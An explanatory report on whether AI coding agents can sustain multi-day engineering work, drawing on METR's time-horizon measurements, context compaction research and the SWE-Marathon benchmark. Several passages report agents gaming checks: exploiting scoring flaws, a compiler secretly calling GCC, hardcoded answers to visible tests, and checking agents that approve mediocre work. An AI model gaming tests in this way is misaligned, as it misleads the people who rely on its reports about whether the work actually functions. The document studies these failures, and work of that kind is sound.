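# Whether AI models can sustain multi-day engineering work, and what that says about replacing engineers

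## Task length, running time and replacing a job

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software in a loop. It edits a file or runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it stops or someone stops it. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, sometimes helper agents, and rules for when to continue. Early products were designed for users to set a small task, wait a few minutes and reply. Engineers now also leave agents running for hours or weeks, and people now often cite these runs to argue that AI will soon take over engineers' jobs.

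People arguing about whether AI can replace engineers tend to merge three claims: that a model sometimes completes a task that would take a skilled person a day, that a model can carry work over several days reliably and without help, and that a model can replace an engineer. They often cite evidence for one as evidence for another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a graph of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts that the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The graph covers tasks, not whole jobs, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share it on social media while implying or stating outright that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce.

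An agent may complete a long job sometimes but not reliably, partly because the chance of failure grows with each stage. If a five-day job has five day-long stages, and each must come out right before the next can begin, an agent that gets each stage right half the time finishes the whole job about 3% of the time. At 90% per stage it finishes 59% of the time, and at 98% about 90%. This calculation assumes that stages fail independently and that the agent never goes back to repair an earlier one. Agents do go back, so the real odds may be much better, but only observation can show by how much. METR (2026) says that where failure has serious consequences and checking is hard, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile. Halving the number of human interventions need not halve the human work, since the remaining failures may be harder to sort out.

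### Two different clocks

Task length is the time a skilled person would need for a piece of work. Running time is how long the agent, or a team of agents, works by the clock. If an engineer would need 20 hours to move a company's billing system to a new database and an agent does it in two, the task length is 20 hours and the running time is two. Another agent might run for a week on a job that a person would finish in a day, because it keeps trying approaches that fail and rerunning slow tests. The two-hour run is better evidence of ability, even though the week-long run would make a better headline.

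METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs, and that agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that METR sets task lengths by timing people with relevant expertise, since the time a random person needed would mean little. Those people are new to the particular code, however. A task that takes them eight hours may take much less time for an engineer who has maintained the system for years, so an eight-hour task is not the same as a day of that engineer's work.

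A long run can also consist of many short tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

The longest runs often mix the two kinds of work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a two-week project at the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen agents running Anthropic's model Claude worked on a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. They worked in nearly 2,000 separate sessions, so even if all sixteen ran round the clock, the average session lasted under three hours.

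### How a long run works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends this text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. These steps can repeat hundreds of times. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool request, whether or not the job is done. Sometimes that message is a question, which nobody is there to answer if the run is unattended.

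Each call includes the history so far, so the text keeps growing, and it has to fit inside the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the window of Claude Fable 5 as one million tokens. The practical limit is often lower, because a model's reasoning gets worse as its input grows, a problem engineers call context rot.

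When the history nears the context limit, most harnesses compact it. They have a model summarise the work so far, discard the history from the context and continue from the summary. The full record usually stays in storage, but going back to it for each compaction would be slow and expensive. In Tirmazi and colleagues' example of a session with 800,000 tokens of history, a fresh 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write. The next compaction therefore starts from the previous summary, so a fact missing from one summary will be missing from later ones unless the agent comes across it again.

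A summary can also change what the agent is trying to do. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file, a.py, but leave them alone in another, b.py. After the agent finished with a.py, the harness compacted its history, and the new summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so and the code broke. The error went undetected because each later step was consistent with the faulty summary. In the paper's tests, which used fairly small open models, about nine in ten compaction failures were plain omissions rather than alterations of this kind.

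Compaction is much more likely to lose some kinds of instruction than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The percentages are approximate, because AI judges did the sorting and a second judge found a somewhat higher overall loss than the first, but the difference between the categories is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

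In another of their experiments, agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary had lost about one rule and the tenth about two. Models varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly all three. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Yet more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to benchmark scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues think that's because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files. But a request to stay out of the payments code may exist only in the conversation, in which case the agent couldn't recover it from those files.

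Saved files can make up for much of an agent's lost history. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding tasks that an agent had already solved in three out of three attempts, and allowed only as many further steps as the original run had needed. When interrupted three-quarters of the way through and left with the saved code but no history, the agent still finished 72% of the tasks. A summary one-tenth the length of the history raised that to 86%. For web research interrupted at the same stage, the figure was only 35% even with a summary, because the findings were mostly in the conversation. Agents that were missing information tended to repeat finished work until they ran out of steps. They were more likely to stop early with the wrong result when a summary had presented a tentative finding as settled. The coding histories averaged only about 9,000 tokens, so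 these percentages are weak evidence of how likely an agent is to finish a week-long project.

Harnesses could guard against such distortion by labelling what they carry over. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) finds that harnesses differ in how much information they give an agent about its compacted state, for instance that a statement in the summary is an earlier claim and not a verified fact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a run may fail after a compaction for unrelated reasons.

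The usual protection is to store important information outside the context window. Agents write progress notes to files and save their code in Git, a version-control system that records changes and can restore earlier versions. A new session can then read the notes and continue the work, provided they contain the necessary information. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe what can happen without such notes. On Monday an agent proposes a faulty line for a build script, and fixing it takes 40 minutes, including one wrong fix. On Wednesday a new session in the same project proposes the same line. Mistaken notes also cause problems, because every later session starts from them.

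Some harnesses restart agents on purpose. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic distinguished compaction, in which the same agent continues with a shortened history, from a reset, in which a new agent starts with written notes from the previous one. Resets had been essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, and the engineer stopped using resets. Carlini's simpler harness was a few lines of script that ran indefinitely, starting a new session whenever the last one ended.

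Work can also be divided among helper agents. The Anthropic engineer used one to turn a short request into a specification, another to build the software and a third to check it. The planning agent was told to avoid fine technical detail, because a mistake there would have carried into everything built on it. However, requirements can get lost at each handover. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in office work, where an agent researches a topic and has lost a formatting rule from the original request by the time it edits the document. The paper's harness therefore compares the finished product with that request and fixes any omissions.

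Agents working in parallel can interfere with each other's work. Carlini's sixteen agents made good progress while there were many separate failing tests to fix. When they turned to compiling the core of the Linux operating system, which is effectively one large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. They made progress again after Carlini had an established compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for faults in a different part. In August 2026 Anthropic also said coordination is much harder when agents depend on one another, as they do in larger software projects.

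Agents need tests to find out when they have gone wrong, because their own judgement is a poor substitute. The Anthropic engineer found that agents confidently praised mediocre work, and that even a separate checking agent would at first identify a real problem and then reason its way to approving the result anyway. An automatic test is stricter, but it checks only what its author thought of, and an agent will work just as hard to pass a flawed test as a sound one. Carlini wrote that most of the effort on the compiler went into the tests and the environment the agents worked in. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks. The agents wrote the compiler, but they had human help even if nobody typed a correction into a session, because a person was still noticing what went wrong and changing the conditions they worked under.

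### The rest of an engineer's job

In the billing system example, before anyone can write the 20 hours of code, somebody has to find out which old invoices must remain reproducible, and settle the question when the finance department and the lawyers disagree. Somebody also has to decide whether the move is worth making, given what else the team could build. If another team's reports use the same tables, the two teams have to agree on a date. A colleague reviews the changes and may reject them. After the release, an engineer watches the live system, gets up at night if payments start to fail, and decides whether to go back to the old version. If customers have been charged twice, someone has to explain why and take responsibility.

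An agent could help with all of these duties and might do some of them well, but a coding task with a clear specification and an automatic check tests almost none of them. METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no program can score. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy and Claude executing the work. On the compiler project, Carlini chose the goal, decided what counted as success and judged the result. Carlini, who used to test companies' software for security holes, was uneasy about programmers releasing code they had never personally verified.

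Even a very long time horizon would not settle whether an AI could replace an engineer. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could take a person's place on a three-year project, with the same feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's job entirely alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so the results cannot show which is right.

"Replace" also has more than one meaning. A drop-in replacement would take over an engineer's whole job as it stands. A company might instead reorganise the work so that four engineers with agents do what ten did, eliminating six jobs even though no agent could do any one of them in full. Anthropic's published judgments of whether Claude could replace Anthropic's own engineers are about its ability, while employment figures also reflect budgets, demand and management decisions.

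There are therefore two questions for the cases. Can current models sustain engineering work for several days, to the standard its users require, with no human intervention after the first instruction? If so, how much of an engineer's job would that cover?

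## METR's time horizon measurements

Arguments over whether AI can do several days of engineering work often start from METR's time horizon graph. Transformer reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the benchmark behind the graph the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. To produce each point, METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to the results to get a single number.

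### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method and applies it to 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a developer between one and 30 seconds, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest are software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

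METR first has skilled professionals attempt the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* draws on more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. This excludes the many failed attempts on the harder tasks, where only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A review of the paper adds that METR paid bonuses for speed or success, and that an attempt counted as a failure if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

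Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR first tries a new model on a small practice set to choose a suitable harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, without human help. Software scores the runs. If a task yields a score instead of a pass or a fail, METR sets a threshold based on human performance and counts any lower score as a failure. Agents sometimes earn the score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so human reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

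The last step is to fit a curve to the results. It treats each doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty. In mathematical terms, the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h50)^b)

Here P(t) is the estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h50 is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h50, the formula gives one half whatever the value of b. The 80% horizon, h80, is the length at which P is 0.8. Putting that into the formula gives (h80/h50)^b = 1/4, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

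b = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80)

A small b means that the two horizons are far apart. The model's chance of success then declines slowly as tasks get longer, but the model also fails fairly often on short ones.

### A worked example

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.48 times the second, so b is 1.386 divided by 1.701, or about 0.815. A 40-hour task is 17.5 times as long as the 50% horizon. Raising 17.5 to the power 0.815 gives 10.3, and 1/(1 + 10.3) is about 9%. On an eight-hour task the same curve gives 26%.

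METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. These give a b of about 0.53, with success rates of 58% on an eight-hour task and 37% on a 40-hour one. That is a big improvement on GPT-5 in six months. But the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold while the 80% horizon grew only two and a half times, so most of the gain was in what the model could sometimes do. (METR changed its task suite between the two estimates, so the comparison is rough.)

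The 40-hour figures are extrapolations, since the longest task in the original suite was 30 hours. The curve is even less trustworthy at very high success rates. It gives GPT-5 a 98% horizon of about 70 seconds and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 33 seconds, which would make Opus 4.6, the stronger model, less reliable. That result comes from the shape of the curve and probably has little to do with the models. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be distorted by a few broken ones.

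An estimated 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, a range that includes GPT-5's time horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an engineer who often delegates the same kind of job could learn whether the agent is good at it. With an unfamiliar job, the engineer wouldn't know which third it belonged to, and running the agent again might not help.

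### From one hour to 27 hours

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days (seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. On that trend, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

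METR also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed between models. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although o1 was failing at harder tasks. Both kinds of failure matter in a run of several days, because nobody is there to break the loop or tell the agent to keep going.

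By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks, and METR had too few hard ones left to distinguish between the models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others.

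The same models got different estimates under the new suite. The table gives METR's 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
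| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

After METR added tasks to its test suite, its time horizon estimate rose 55% for GPT-5 and fell 57% for GPT-4. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but found that this accounted for little of the change. The new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, so they don't contradict the earlier ones, but a model's horizon clearly depends on which tasks METR includes.

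Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks later and nearly exhausted the new suite too. In early March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought that forecast much too low. Cotra advises against taking the 12 hours literally. If b stays at 0.53, the ends of the interval imply success rates of 26% and 57% on a 40-hour task.

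When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It needed longer tasks before it could say much more about the best models.

METR published results on longer tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

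The 27 hours can't be compared directly with the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because the two figures come from different tasks and the earlier one was very uncertain. Comparing them would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would have grown from 12 hours to 68 over nine months. METR's rate is the better guide to the speed of progress, and the 27 hours is the better guide to the current level.

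The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding whether to leave an agent alone, and it is much shorter. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was nearly fourteen times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours if its curve were as steep as GPT-5's, or about two hours if its curve were as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's. These estimates are calculated from older models' curves, not measured by METR, and the true figure could lie outside this range.

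Some much higher figures are extrapolations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a reconstruction that converts scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons. It gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of 27 hours on METR's new tasks two months later. Naam also thinks the 26.7-hour figure is far too high, because OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work imply much shorter horizons.

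### Work that is hard to score

The 27-hour figure covers tasks whose results a program can check. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a program can check the solutions immediately. It works less well for choices like which research direction to pursue, where the answer may take months to emerge or may never be clear. So a model could improve quickly on METR's original kind of task without improving as much on the rest of an engineer's work.

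METR therefore included tasks that call for judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines inside one company. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

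Designing an evaluation resembles the early stages of an engineering project. Somebody has to decide what is worth measuring, notice how the measurement could go wrong, and produce something colleagues will want to use. An agent can write flawless code for an evaluation that nobody needs. Many human proposals would presumably fail too, so how bad the result is depends partly on how often the same staff would find a human colleague's proposal useful. The result still suggests that a model can have a time horizon of more than a day on tidy tasks and be weak at deciding what the task should be.

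The weakness may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research.

### Objections to the tasks and the human timings

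Because the suite has few long tasks, a handful of results can greatly change a strong model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model can gain a lot by getting a few of the tasks of eight hours or more right, whether through luck or overfitting to that kind of problem. The assumed shape of the curve then turns those few successes into a much longer horizon. METR accepts much of this criticism, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 reduced the problem somewhat, lowering the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR next introduced harder tasks in the November update.

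The human completion times are another weak point, especially for long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's times were all too long or too short by about as much as people differ in speed, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

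ErnestScribbler also accounted for the people who failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If most people who try a task give up, the time of the few who finish understates its difficulty, and METR's usual method gives an agent too little credit for solving it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and that could change the doubling time as well. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

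Kwa and colleagues had already said they were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. A batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's estimate, so it shifts the trend line up more than it changes the slope. That is a good reason to trust the growth rate, but it doesn't help an employer judge whether today's model can do a 20-hour job.

Even the growth rate depends on how human time relates to difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between about two minutes and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes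 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of an hour, so some of the rapid growth between them probably came from crossing this easier range. The best models of 2026 are well past it, so it can't explain their recent growth.

Critics also object that the tasks are unrealistically tidy. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while real work often has none of these. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Kwa and colleagues said this didn't rule out slower improvement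 on the work that would have to be automated to replace engineers.

Even the messier tasks were scored automatically. METR reports that in later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If so, the 27-hour horizon may be a very poor guide to how an agent would handle, for example, a vague customer complaint. For anyone asking about jobs, the tidiness of the tasks seems to be the most serious objection, because adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't address it.

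METR's timings come from people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues measured how much difference that makes by having both outside contractors and the maintainers make a small set of changes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. For a company with experienced staff, the maintainers' times are the relevant ones because they show how much work the agent would save.

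Dividing 27 hours by those ratios gives between 1.5 and about 5.5 hours of a maintainer's time. The true figure is probably higher, because the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer. Learning an unfamiliar program takes up much of a short job but less of a long one. METR concedes that its task lengths probably overstate the time professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs.

### A 27-hour horizon and a working week

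METR estimates that the best public model would succeed about half the time on a self-contained task that would take a skilled newcomer 27 hours, or a little more than three working days, given clear instructions and a program to score the result. The estimate applies to tasks of this kind, not to everything an engineer does in three days. Shifting the success curves of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to a 27-hour horizon gives success rates of 42% and 45% on a 40-hour task.

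Those figures are impressive, and they count only unaided success. An agent that often finishes a week's task without help does far more than autocomplete code. But more than half of the 40-hour attempts would still fail, and METR's pass-or-fail scoring doesn't distinguish a nearly finished program from a useless one. The agent would be very valuable if an engineer could repair most of the failures in an hour, but it might save much less time than the success rate suggests if finding the fault meant reading everything the agent had written.

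Most engineers spend their week on several shorter tasks rather than one 40-hour task. Suppose a week's work could be divided into twenty two-hour tasks, all as tidy as METR's. The same two curves give success rates of 89% and 80% on each task, so the agent would fail two to four of the twenty. Unless good tests already existed, somebody would have to check all twenty to find the failures. If later tasks depended on earlier ones, a single undetected failure could spoil several others.

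## Tests made of very long software tasks

METR's curves give estimates for a 40-hour task, but METR fitted them mostly to shorter tasks. During 2026, several research groups tested agents directly on software projects that would take a skilled person weeks, and most of the attempts failed. An agent may fail a long task because it gets worse as the work goes on, or only because a long task has more stages where something can go wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how much failure to expect from the extra stages alone.

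### Compounding, retries and a constant rate of failure

On a job with five day-long stages, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each stage finishes the job 33% of the time, compared with 3% for an agent with a 50% chance. If an agent notices every failure and retries the stage once, it fails a stage only when both attempts fail. The 80% agent then completes each stage 96% of the time and the whole job 82% of the time, while the 50% agent completes each stage 75% of the time and the whole job 24% of the time.

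One retry helps that much only if the agent detects its failures. If the 80% agent detects only half of them, it finishes the job 53% of the time. The retry also needs a fair chance of succeeding. An agent that failed because it misread the specification may well misread it again.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has applied the same reasoning to every minute of a task. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of task length, and a single failure sinks the task. Success then falls by half with every additional 50% horizon, much as a radioactive material decays by half-lives:

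P(t) = 2^(-t/h50)

As in METR's curve, t is the task length and h50 is the 50% time horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours. To succeed on 98% of 40-hour tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,370 hours, or roughly eight months of a person's working time.

Ord's formula fits measured success rates only loosely. METR's estimates of 80% horizons ranged from a quarter to a fourteenth of the 50% horizons, whereas the formula predicts a third. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than the formula predicts from their 50% horizons, but METR's curves suggest that they do better than predicted on long tasks. For a 200-hour task and a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives a success rate below 1%, while curves shaped like those of GPT-5 and Claude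 Opus 4.6 give 16% and 26%. At that length, though, METR's figures depend on the curve shape it assumed.

Differences between tasks could explain much of the mismatch. Suppose an agent gets each stage right 98% of the time on half of its five-stage jobs, and 50% of the time on the other half. It would finish 90% of the easier jobs and 3% of the harder ones, or 47% overall. Calculating from its average success rate of 74% per stage would give only 22%. GPT-5's results partly fit this pattern, since it always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others.

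One failed stage also doesn't have to mean the whole task fails. When a test fails, the agent can go back and repair the earlier stage, so good automatic checks can raise the odds of finishing well above the product of the stages' individual success rates. Early mistakes lower those odds. Suppose an agent moving a billing system stores amounts of money in a format that loses fractions of a cent, and no test covers this. Every later stage then builds on slightly wrong figures and is less likely to succeed.

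### Twenty projects in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. Eight involve rebuilding or extending software tools and libraries, five involve building working copies of products such as Slack and Excel, five are machine-learning projects, and two are optimisation problems. Agents received written instructions, a starting environment and, in most cases, tests they could run as they worked. Stricter hidden checks decided the final result. The time limit ranged from two to ten hours, depending on the project, and the agents didn't know what it was.

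One of the projects is a chat service like Slack. Its three servers must share the same data, keep each channel's messages in a consistent order when people write to different servers at once, and keep working when one server crashes. The service must also work with IRC, a much older chat system. The first checks are 129 tests of the programming interface, 11 of the IRC connection and three of behavior after a crash. An AI agent then opens the product in a browser and tries to use it as a customer would. One run passed the server tests but failed because the browser check found that users couldn't get past the registration window.

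For another project, a C compiler written from scratch, hidden tests compare its behaviour with that of GCC, an established compiler, on about 900 programs. These tests are not enough by themselves, because a program could pass them by secretly calling GCC to do the work. In *SWE-Marathon*, a conference talk about the benchmark, Desai (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini wrote such a program. A separate check of which programs the compiler starts detected this, and the run scored zero.

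Desai and colleagues tested nine models in 13 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted each project five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30%. The figures in the talk differ slightly from the paper's. In the talk, the best result is 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 12% at a much lower cost.

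The runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens, and the largest used 877 million. Agents wrote only about 0.5% of these, or about 150,000 per run. Nearly all the rest was history that the harness resent with each call, so total token count is a poor measure of how much engineering an agent did.

In the talk, Desai also describes a run in which the model GLM-5.2 worked for 9.4 hours on a replacement for Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent first read the existing code and examples. Its first full test run passed none of 325 tests. It then spent hours editing, testing and debugging one subsystem after another, including page routing and caching. The run shows that an agent can keep making repairs long after failing every test, though Desai doesn't say whether the finished work passed.

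A 26% success rate on projects this long is higher than expected if agents fail at a constant rate. If every project took 100 hours, that success rate would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 51 hours under Ord's formula, nearly twice the 27 hours that METR reported for the best public models five months later. The difference may arise because the contributors' time estimates are too long, or because agents are unusually good at rebuilding software whose behaviour they can look up. Success can also depend on the particular pairing of model and project. In one set of runs, agents had to move a robot-control model from one machine-learning library to another and make it faster. GPT-5.5 passed most of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one in ten and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none in ten, although Opus models did best across the benchmark.

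Newer models have surpassed all the models tested here, so 26% is better read as a minimum for December 2026 than as the current success rate. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that time horizons have roughly tripled since June. If that held for these 20 projects, a rough projection would put the success rate now at 39% to 46% using METR's curves, or 64% using Ord's.

Newer models have scores on a different test of larger coding tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on changes to open-source software. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, had made the tasks larger and the marking stricter than in the previous version, on which Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6%. Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. These drops show that a high score on smaller tasks can fall considerably on a harder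 test, but not how much of the fall came from the larger tasks, because the marking changed too.

### How the runs failed

To find out why runs failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed attempts at ten of the projects, none of them product copies. They excluded test-system crashes and cases with too little evidence, which left 526 failures.

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
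|---|---|---|
| Faulty work | 41.6% | A program for a graphics chip misread the order of its data. The default test data didn't reveal the mistake. |
| Out of time | 31.4% | A tool for analysing Java code passed only 42.8% of its main tests when its three hours ended. |
| Gaming the checks | 15.4% | A C compiler produced handwritten answers to the visible tests. |
| Stopping too early | 7.6% | An agent submitted a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. |
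| Poor self-checking | 4.0% | An agent's own tests reported 34,212 passes and no failures, but wrongly accepted cases that the official tests did not. |

The last row understates how common weak self-checking was, because GPT-5.5 assigned each failure to a single main category. It recorded some weakness in the agent's own testing in 524 of the 526 failures. A high count is to be expected, since most faults that reach a final submission have by definition escaped the agent's tests. Weak testing still matters for the retry arithmetic, because an agent that sees 34,212 passes and no failures has no reason to try again.

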